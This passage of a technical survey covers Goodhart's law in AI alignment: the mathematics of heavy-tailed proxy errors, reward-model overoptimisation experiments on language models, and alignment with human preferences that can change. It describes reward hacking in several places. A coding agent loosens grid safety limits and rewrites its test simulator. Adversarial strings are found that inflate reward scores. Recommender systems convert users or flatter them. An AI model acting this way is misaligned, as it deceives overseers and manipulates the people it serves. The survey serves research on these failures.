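| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With the normal error, harder selection always increases V. With the power-law error, it increases V up to a threshold of about 3, and then V falls back towards 0, its average over all options. Comparing the standard deviations would not predict this, since the power-law error's is smaller (about 0.87).

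The outcomes differ because the most likely way to reach a high total depends on how the error is distributed. When both parts are normal, a V of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times more likely than a V of 0 with an error of 10, so high scorers usually have both a high V and a large error. When the error follows the power law, an error of 5 is only about eight times more likely than an error of 10, while a V of 5 is hundreds of thousands of times less likely than a V of 0. High scorers therefore tend to have an ordinary V and a very large error.

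Thomas and Kwa proved general versions of both results in a technical sequel, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. If large errors become rare faster than any exponential, and V has a finite average but no upper limit, expected V rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and large values of V are sufficiently rarer than large errors, expected V returns to its overall average. For this to happen, the ratio of the probability of a large error to that of a large V must grow somewhat faster than the threshold.

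When both V and the error X are heavy-tailed, a very high score usually comes almost entirely from one of them. If V exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*² and X exceeds it with probability 1/*x*⁴, the high scores come from V and selection works well. If the two probabilities are swapped, the high scores come from the error.

The return to the average that Thomas and Kwa call "catastrophic" means only that all the selection was wasted. As long as V and X are independent, selection can't do worse on average than a random choice, because for any given error X, the filter removes only the options with the lowest V.

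Thomas and Kwa had in mind a case where people use an untrusted AI system to produce alignment research and keep the proposals that human judges rate highest. If the value of good proposals is light-tailed and the judges' errors are heavy-tailed, the top-rated proposal may be no better than a random document. Nobody knows how the value of such proposals is distributed, so Thomas and Kwa recommend looking for a method of judging whose errors are light-tailed.

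### How selective to be

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies cases where V has a limit. In its simplest model, V is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With an exponential error, which lies on the border between light and heavy tails, expected V rises and then levels off as selection gets stronger. With a power-law error, it rises and then falls back to 0.5, its overall average.

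They derived a rough guide to how far selection can safely go in the power-law case. If the correlation between U and V across all options is ρ, nobody should select a smaller share of the options than

√(1/ρ² − 1).

With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping roughly the top half, and with 0.99, the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, far higher than most real measures could reach.

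The guide is much too strict in some other cases. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave V a power-law tail thinner than the error's, the trouble began only when selection reached about one option in four million. The guide's stopping point was about one in 256. In their calculations with a log-normal error, which is also heavy-tailed, expected V rose, fell and rose again, but they warn that these calculations may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, Thomas and Kwa's theorem implies that it must eventually reverse, because V has an upper limit and the error does not.

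### When the error depends on V

Independence is a strong assumption. Thomas and Kwa expect ambitious plans to have larger effects, good or bad, and to be harder to evaluate. They showed that without independence, selection can do worse than random choice even if the proxy's errors average zero at every level of true value. Suppose half of all plans are worth 10 and a judge always scores them correctly. The other half are worth 0, and the judge scores them 20 too high or 20 too low equally often. The errors average zero for both kinds of plan, but every plan that scores above 10 is worth 0, while a random plan is worth 5 on average.

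Reducing a proxy's error can also make selection work less well. Suppose V is standard normal and the error is independent of it and normal with a standard deviation of 2. An option with a score of *u* then has an expected V of *u*/5, so harder selection keeps raising expected V, though slowly. If the error is then removed for every option with V outside the range from −1 to 1, the proxy becomes more accurate, but excellent options lose the occasional large overestimates that selection relied on. Very high scores now nearly always come from mediocre options with large errors, and expected V never gets far above 1 at high thresholds.

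Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence more systematically. In their first case, V and X are jointly normal with an average of zero. If V has variance *a*, X has variance *b*, and their covariance is *c*, then the expected V at a proxy score of *u* is

E(V | U = u) = u(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The numerator contains the covariance of V with U, and the denominator contains the variance of U. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, expected V is half of *u*, as in the table's column for normal errors. A negative c can raise expected V. If a judge marks good options down a little and bad ones up, with a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = −0.4, expected V is 4/3 of *u*, because an option must be very good to score well despite being marked down.

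But with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.5/2, so expected V is −*u*/4. An option that scores 8 has an expected V of −2 and an expected error of +10. Selecting for higher U lowers expected V from the start, because U and V are negatively correlated (about −0.35) across all options. Anyone who could check V in a few hundred ordinary cases would reject this proxy. In the normal model, a proxy that is useful in ordinary cases is equally useful at extremes, so the model cannot represent a good proxy that turns bad.

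Majka and El-Mhamdi give names to three ways in which Goodhart's law can appear as selection becomes harder:

| Type | What happens to expected V | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | It rises towards its maximum, although U and V become uncorrelated among the selected options | V and X both normal, with V varying more |
| Weak | It stays below some level short of its maximum | Normal V with an independent power-law error |
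| Strong | It falls to its minimum | The worst options get the largest errors |

The benign case is harmless for the same reason that height remains a useful guide among the tallest basketball players, although it correlates only weakly with skill within that group. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" for any case where the correlation among top options becomes negative, even if V only returns to its average.)

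For the strong case, Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a model in which V is never below 0 and averages 1, and the error tends to be larger when V is lower. Job applicants might fit this model if the weakest exaggerated the most. When the chance of an error above *x* falls as 1/*x*², applicants scoring above 100 have an expected V of about 0.0001. When it falls as 1/*x*³, their expected V is only about 0.000001. The lighter tail makes huge errors rarer, but the outcome is worse in this model because only the very weakest applicants can still make them.

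If V has no lower limit, selecting hard on a proxy can do unlimited damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example in which the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, but has a slightly heavier tail when V is lower. As selection on the proxy gets stronger, expected V falls towards minus infinity.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose user gradually comes to want whatever the system has already shown. The proxy, U, underestimated how quickly this happens. Across 100,000 candidate systems, U had a correlation of 0.8 with the true value, V. The candidate with the highest V scored about 56,500 on V. The candidate with the highest U scored about 61,100 on U but only 986 on V. They do not treat this small simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but they suspect that feedback between a system and its users often produces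 heavy-tailed errors.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. A proxy for human preferences leaves many things unconstrained, so the error can grow in many directions, and nobody can measure the tail of the error distribution in advance. The paper concludes that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimise. Not knowing how heavy the tail is justifies caution, but it is not evidence that the tail is heavy. A heavy tail alone would only make selection useless. For selection to do harm by pushing V below its average, large errors must also be more common among bad options.

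### How much would a safe objective have to specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy U must contain about V for the result of optimizing U to be safe. In their setup, a designer writes U to score outcomes, and a highly capable machine then learns how the world works and picks the plan with the highest expected U.

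Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if expected V falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline, the contemporary value, is the best expected V from the behaviour of a machine that knows nothing about the world or about V. Such a machine will achieve little. An untrained robot, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, leaving things much as they were. The lower baseline, the primordial value, is the best expected V from a machine that understands the world perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal. This machine could be far more destructive, because it might rearrange everything to suit that goal. The threshold can be anywhere between the baselines, up to the contemporary value, so how bad a "catastrophe" is depends on where someone sets it.

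Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that U must contain about V if the machine is to stay above the threshold:

I(V; U) ≥ (1/p) × D(s ‖ q).

Here *s* is the safety threshold and *q* is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D(s ‖ q) measures how far apart they are, and equals s log(s/q) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − q)). *p* is the highest probability, averaged over the possible environments, with which a capable machine could bring about any one outcome.

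The factor 1/*p* arises because the designer writes U before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. If the machine probably can't reach any given good outcome, U must in effect contain a long list of them, so that the possible outcome it ranks highest is a good one.

In the simplest version of the model, every outcome is worth either 1 or 0, and *q* is the share worth 1. If *q* is one in a thousand, the threshold is 0.5, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, then D is about 4 bits and the minimum is about 4 million bits. That is half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to require far more information. For a machine that maintains a company's software, an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and test results. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the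 list might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures do not come from the theorem, so the conclusion that a safe objective is impractical depends on estimates of how rare and how attainable good outcomes are.

The theorem also requires that the values of different outcomes be independent and follow the same distribution. Knowing that one outcome is good then doesn't help predict the value of any other, even one that differs from it by a single comma. The set of outcomes the machine can reach must also be independent of V.

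Real values are not like this, and Marklund and colleagues extended the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value. Here *p* is the probability that at least one outcome in a group is attainable. They argue that similar outcomes are usually attainable together or not at all, in which case grouping barely changes *p*. But if a group contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million, a capable machine can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the minimum in the example falls from 4 million bits to about 6. The minimum therefore depends heavily on whether people's values follow broad patterns, such as "nobody dies", that a machine can satisfy in many ways.

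Marklund and colleagues have in mind failures like that of a coding agent rewarded for reducing outages on an electricity grid and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered by sensors, so the agent loosens the safety limits and rewrites the simulator so that the software still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible tricks to forbid in advance.

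### Why limited capability can help

Even a proxy that contains very little information can be useful to a machine of limited capability. Marklund and colleagues proved that for any amount of information, however small, there is some proxy and some level of selection pressure at which expected V exceeds the contemporary value. They call this Goldilocks' law. Their model limits the machine by penalising it for moving away from the best behaviour available without information. The theorem requires only that, among behaviours that look equally good in advance, some turn out better than others.

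Suppose the grid's operators have two maintenance schedules and no reason to prefer either. A crude count of outages might be enough to show which is better. With that count as its proxy, a machine that can only choose between the schedules would improve the grid, but one that can also rewrite the simulator might cause a blackout. The theorem guarantees a safe and useful level of capability only for some suitable proxy, and it does not specify that level.

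The information bound applies to an objective the designer fixes once, before the machine learns about the world. A machine that kept asking what people wanted would not need every answer in advance. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such updating would prevent catastrophe. They also leave open whether the danger extends to systems that, like many current AI systems, stop learning before release, since these may not pursue any fixed objective.

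### Optimisation without filtering

Thomas and Kwa acknowledge that training an AI system differs from drawing options at random and keeping the best, because training methods favour some solutions for many reasons besides their scores. Filtering also requires a population of options, and the size of the tails depends on that population. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues instead study machines that learn by trial and error.

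In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) define an optimiser much more broadly, as any process that, as its power grows, concentrates probability on the outcomes with the highest U. They suppose that developers can guarantee that U agrees closely with V almost everywhere, and ask whether such a U could still lead every optimiser of this kind to the worst possible outcome.

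In most of the models Cross and colleagues studied, a proxy can pass a test of its accuracy and still lead a powerful optimiser to the worst outcome. In one example, a machine controls two railway switches. People rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. A proxy that copies the first three ratings but gives the crash 1.0 is wrong about only one setting, but a powerful optimiser will choose that setting. Cross and colleagues proved that when the possible outcomes form a continuous range, such a proxy exists for any test that allows some error, however strict the test is. They construct the proxy by adding a spike to V at its worst point, thin enough for the test to miss.

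These proofs show that a disastrous proxy can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say that their spiked proxy is not particularly natural and that they would expect most natural proxies to work well under a strict test. Estimating the danger would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce. Their results show that Goodhart's law does not depend on filtering, but they do not replace Thomas and Kwa's calculations of how V changes on average.

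They also considered proxies that include everything people care about but get the trade-offs wrong. A machine running a restaurant might correctly value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but give too much weight to the number. It could then spend its whole budget on cheap ingredients and serve as many bad meals as possible. Such a machine will still make any available change that improves one without worsening the other. How bad the result can be depends on the worst option that leaves no such change available, much as Green's loss depended on what Red could buy.

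### When a proxy changes its meaning

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* praised its use of mathematics but thought that treating error as independent noise misses the usual reason for concern, which resembles Garrabrant's extremal failure. In unfamiliar situations, U and V may be unrelated or even move in opposite directions. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than humans. An expert can usually tell whether a research proposal is good, but perhaps not if it contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer did not expect such errors to behave like random noise.

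The assumption that a judge's errors are independent of V is partly defensible. Some features that mislead a judge, such as an optimistic tone or impressive vocabulary, may have little to do with whether a plan works, so an independent error might describe them fairly well. But the plans most likely to contain deliberate manipulation are probably not a random sample, and their authors may well want something other than V.

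A proxy can also fail this way without heavy tails or a wide range of options. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a language model gives one of three answers to a question:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Trick | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

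The proxy score is positively correlated with quality because the trick is rare. A random answer has an average quality of 0.74. If we take five answers and keep the one with the highest score, the average rises to about 0.84, since we usually get a good answer. If we take a hundred, at least one uses the trick 87% of the time and always gets the highest score, so the average falls to about 0.47. We might well miss the problem if we checked only a few dozen random answers.

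Another error unlike noise occurs when U omits something people value. Neth examines a 2020 theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell about a machine that maximises such a proxy in a world with limited resources. The machine will eventually drive every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because anything spent on those features could have gone towards raising U.

Whether V falls depends on the starting point and on how low the features omitted from the proxy can go. In Neth's example, V is the sum of happiness and beauty, neither can be negative, and resources limit how much of both is possible. A machine that maximises only happiness ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so V is 4.25. If it started with 3 units of each, V falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, V rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, because beauty can fall no further than zero.

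### Do the results need a single V?

Some of these results do not require V to be unique. Neth points out that the model of omitted features works equally well if V's unit or zero point changes, and that some of its conclusions assume even less about V. The tail results also hold under these changes, because changing V's units does not make a light tail heavy. But a ranking of outcomes is not enough for the tail results, because the top of the scale could be stretched by any amount without changing the order, giving V a tail of any weight.

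None of this helps if several sets of preferences fit the person equally well, because the error X then has no definite size. Thomas and Kwa concede that X may be an unnatural quantity to single out, since the world contains proxies and values but not necessarily a separate error. Maier and colleagues go further and say that even one person rarely has a coherent value function V, although their argument about strong Goodhart compares the proxy with such a function.

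Suppose a proxy adds up the pleasure and the achievement that a project would bring, where the two are independent, pleasure has a heavy tail and achievement is normally distributed. Selecting harder on this proxy raises expected pleasure without limit, while expected achievement returns to its average. The selection therefore succeeds if V is pleasure and achievement is the error, but fails if it is the other way around. If no fact about the person determines which of the two is V, there is also no fact about whether the selection succeeded.

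## Language models optimised against proxy rewards (2022–2026)

Mathematics can be used to predict how selection will affect V for a given kind of error, but not to determine which kind real proxies have. Since 2022, researchers have investigated this with language models by selecting increasingly hard on a proxy, U, while tracking V. Collecting enough human judgements would be too expensive, so V is usually the score from a second, larger reward model or the share of answers that match an answer key.

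### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and KL divergence

A reward model is a proxy that learns from labelers' comparisons to score answers. Engineers have two main ways to optimise against it. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, so the language model may end up writing answers it would hardly ever have written before training.

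Researchers measure the distance from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)),

where Q(y) is the starting model's probability of giving the answer *y*, and P(y) is the probability after optimisation. Suppose a model gives one of two answers half the time at first and 90% of the time after training. The divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000.

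In reinforcement learning, engineers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. The penalty is meant to keep the model's answers close to the kinds of answers the reward model was trained on.

### The rise and fall of gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Instead of human labellers, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. The gold model's score represented V, and a smaller model's score represented U.

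As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score, measured from the starting model's average:

Best-of-n: V = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how quickly the gains fade. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, but they chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

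If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n formula peaks at a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers. The gold score doesn't fall back to its starting level until 25 nats, or about 200 billion answers. Best-of-n therefore lowers the gold score slowly as the number of answers grows, but reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and so gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also calculated that replacing the proxy each round with one trained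 on fresh comparisons should help. If every round of training follows the same formula, covering the distance *d* in *k* equal rounds adds βd log k to the gold score.

If the proxy's errors were normally distributed and independent of V, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attributed its fall mainly to what Garrabrant called extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. In related experiments, they had seen models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Their GPT-3 models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they cautioned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

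*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. The study used GPT-4 instead of a gold reward model to judge the answers.

An imperfect proxy does not always make V rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Its scores are all wrong, but they rank the answers correctly, so selecting on them does no harm. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which V can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

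### Why a KL penalty can fail

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that keeping the KL divergence small need not protect V if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. In that case, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy score at an arbitrarily small divergence, while V stays about where it started.

The power-law error in the earlier table exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³, so the starting model gives an answer with an error above 10,000 once in a trillion times. If training raises this to once in a thousand and leaves the model otherwise unchanged, the average proxy score rises by about 15, but the divergence from the starting model is only about 0.02 nats. If training instead raises the frequency of errors above a million to once in 100,000 answers, the average rises by the same amount and the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. In both cases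 nearly all the answers are as good as before, so average V hardly changes. With a normal error of standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 15 would take at least 112 nats.

If V and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises expected V without limit. This matches Thomas and Kwa's earlier result for filtering.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but whether training finds one depends on the training process. Kwa and colleagues consider this failure likely in several situations, including when engineers cap the divergence or hold it near a fixed value. Capping the reward would prevent the problem but could create a new error where the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading program with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

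Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (words or parts of words) with each model, and 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence from the original language model and raised the average score by less than 0.03, whereas in the theorem a small divergence can produce enormous errors.

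These are the tails of U, which only suggest that the error X is light-tailed too. If it is, heavy tails cannot explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed, and light-tailed errors independent of V would not have caused a fall. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on V, with the most overrated answers tending to be bad. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, might have heavier tails than public ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in public ones.

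Later work makes the second possibility more plausible. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that public reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but they describe an attack, TOMPA, that searches token sequences directly and finds nonsense with abnormally high scores.

They also deliberately gave the proxy scores heavy tails by raising the absolute value of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. Under the eighth power, scores of 1 and 2 become 1 and 256. The order of the answers stays the same, so best-of-n would choose the same ones, but reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the scores. The gold score rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with a penalty based on Rényi divergence.

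Rényi divergence penalises a model more heavily for making a rare answer much more common. One version is log Σ P(y)²/Q(y). In the power-law example, it gives about 14 nats for the model with errors above 10,000 and 18 for the one with errors above a million, so exploiting rarer errors increases the penalty instead of reducing it.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Engineers would like to know how far they can optimise with a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

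√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence that the engineers allow.

In their mathematical model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share *p* of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain can then be at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

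The limit from K holds however good the data are, because a model that stays close to its starting point cannot concentrate on the best answers. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so a model can do no better than choose the best of these. The best of N normal draws is typically about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. Aouad and colleagues also proved that well-chosen comparisons and a suitable proxy can come within a constant factor of the bound. They advise setting K at about log(pM), since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

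The formula implies steeply diminishing returns to data. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. Doubling √log M from its value at 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They made 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts, up to 300,000 in total. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any *n*.

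For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The formula also fitted well for larger proxies, for a selection method that imitates reinforcement learning, and when random noise reversed about a third of the comparisons. But √log M fitted clearly better than log M only for the larger proxies trained without noise. The number of prompts also grew from 2 to 1,000 as the number of comparisons increased, so some of the improvement may have come from more varied prompts.

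The fits cover only the height of the peak, so they do not show whether gold reward declined or levelled off beyond it. In the mathematical model, it levels off if the proxy scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Average U and average V are then equal, and a larger budget can never lower either. A decline like the one Gao and colleagues measured therefore requires both a shortage of data and a proxy whose scores differ from the expected gold reward given that data.

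### Tasks with checkable answers

Researchers can measure V on mathematics problems without a gold reward model. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) tested three language models on school and competition mathematics and on multiple-choice questions, using several learned reward models as proxies. As n in best-of-n sampling increased from 1 to 1,024, accuracy typically rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With a more cautious selection rule, accuracy didn't fall, but it stopped improving early. The decline therefore also occurs when V is measured without a second reward model.

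Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, found a larger fall on legal questions. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on a proxy score that counted citations, legal jargon and words, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. The score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 during training, and accuracy on a test of 320 yes-or-no questions from 16 legal tasks fell from 50% to 7.2%.

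Most of the fall came from missing answers. The instructions asked the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and it did so for 90% of the questions before training but only 10.9% afterwards. The proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, but the program cut off every response at 256 tokens, which is fewer than 308 words. By the end of training, responses used all 256 tokens, so the program may have stopped the model before it could write the final line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot tell whether this happened or the model learned not to commit to an answer.

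Of the questions it answered, the trained model got 65.7% right, compared with 55.6% before training. The 65.7% comes from only about 35 answers, and on a smaller test set accuracy fell after training. The study also used a single training run and a deliberately crude, hand-built proxy, so it is weak evidence of how often a learned reward model would fail this badly.

### A target fixed in advance

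Each of these studies uses a stipulated value function V. A gold reward model gives any text, however strange, a single score, so its rankings contain no cycles. The language model's outputs cannot alter it, whereas people's values may shift as they use an AI system. The experiments show that proxies diverge from a target with these properties, but they cannot show that humans have such a value function.

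Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that they measured the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem for the philosophical side of the second gap. Survey articles also assume that a true objective exists. Wang and colleagues, for example, define reward hacking by comparison with a "true, unobserved objective".

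The choice of gold model could affect the practical advice. Suppose two gold models fit everything people have said about ordinary answers equally well. Under the first, α is 1 and β is 0.2, as in the earlier example, so engineers should stop at the best of about 1,400 answers. Under the second, α is still 1 but β is 0.1, and the peak comes at about 200 billion answers. Both would support going as far as 1,400, but if nothing determines which gold model is V, there is no correct stopping point between 1,400 and 200 billion.

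An answer key is less arbitrary, because people generally agree that a sum or a point of law has a right answer, but it doesn't determine how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. The table scores the legal model's results in four ways, using the counts implied by Sahoo and Shenk's percentages.

| Way of scoring | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all questions answered correctly | 50% | 7% |
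| Share of given answers that are correct | 56% | 66% |
| Average score with right +1, wrong −1, missing 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Average score with right +1, wrong −3, missing 0 | −0.70 | −0.04 |

Training made the model much worse on the first measure but better on the last, because it rarely answered and so rarely misled anyone. A student practising for an exam might prefer the first measure, while a client about to sign a contract might prefer the last. They could both agree with the whole answer key and still disagree about whether V had fallen.

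## Aligning AI with values it can change (2024–2026)

People may come to want different things after months of using a chatbot or a video feed, whereas a gold reward model or an answer key stays fixed. If V is whatever a person currently values, and those values can be manipulated, as Armstrong argued, a system can score well either by giving people what they want or by getting them to want something easier to supply.

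### A reward function that changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore this and order fast food. The assistant cannot obey both requests. If it were trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it might soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging better habits. Alice would end up truly satisfied, although her earlier self might have been horrified.

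To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extended the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. In the standard model, a system observes a state *s*, takes an action *a*, and receives a reward from a fixed function. In the extended model, the person also has a cognitive state, θ, which includes everything that affects how they judge events, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The probability

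T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

describes how an action changes both the world and the person. If no single way of acting is best according to every θ the person could reach, the situation is "normatively ambiguous".

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob at first dislikes conspiracy theories and scores seeing them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores them at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. The table gives the totals for ten days, counting a day of doing nothing as zero.

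| Who judges the ten days | Conspiracy theories every day | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he is on each day | +800 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +1,000 | 0 |

Both of Bob's reward functions are known exactly, so measurement error, X, does not cause the disagreement. Each version of Bob has a definite V, but the model does not determine which version should judge.

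Engineers who assume that preferences are static write down a single reward function without choosing which of a person's changing judgements to use, so their training method determines it. A recommender system that learns from clicks uses Bob's judgement on each day, because each click reflects his preferences at that moment. It therefore gets more reward by converting him, despite the loss on the first day. Learning a person's preferences once and then training a system on them for long conversations uses the person's judgement from the start. Asking people to rate an answer after reading it resembles using their judgement at the end, which can reward flattery or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues note that matching training methods to judgements in this way depends on simplifying assumptions.

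Planning further ahead can increase a system's incentive to influence people. With day-by-day scoring, converting Bob raises the total score only if the system plans for at least three days. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for a person whose reward function can change once, permanently. If the changed person's average reward can be higher than anything achievable without the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. For example, if influence lowers satisfaction by 100 units once and then adds one unit a day, the gains offset the loss after 100 days.

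A shorter planning horizon does not solve the problem either. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, because it ignores the trust readers will lose later. One that plans further ahead would avoid clickbait, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should aim for.

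| Objective | Who judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards creating preferences that are easy to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Allows any influence the person ends up approving of |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences or make the later person miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Cannot aim for better preferences than those, and can still cause unwanted influence |
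| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided their preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at each moment, with no planning beyond the next step | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One reward function chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
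| ParetoUD | Every version of the person who could come about | Often permits only inaction |

An AI that judges outcomes by a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life. An assistant that follows his initial preferences will make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he becomes.

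These examples show why the simpler definitions fail. A system that counts the preferences it has created can gain by creating convenient ones, as with Bob. A system that ignores them may sacrifice the person's later wishes to their earlier ones, as with Derek. Forbidding all influence on preferences avoids both problems, but it also rules out much of what teachers and therapists do.

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is meant to allow good influence without defining which influence is good. The choice is limited to ways of acting that every reachable version of the person finds at least as good as inaction. From these, the system picks one that cannot be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Such a system could change people in ways that every possible version of them would welcome. But it could do nothing for Bob, because his two versions disagree about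 every action it could take.

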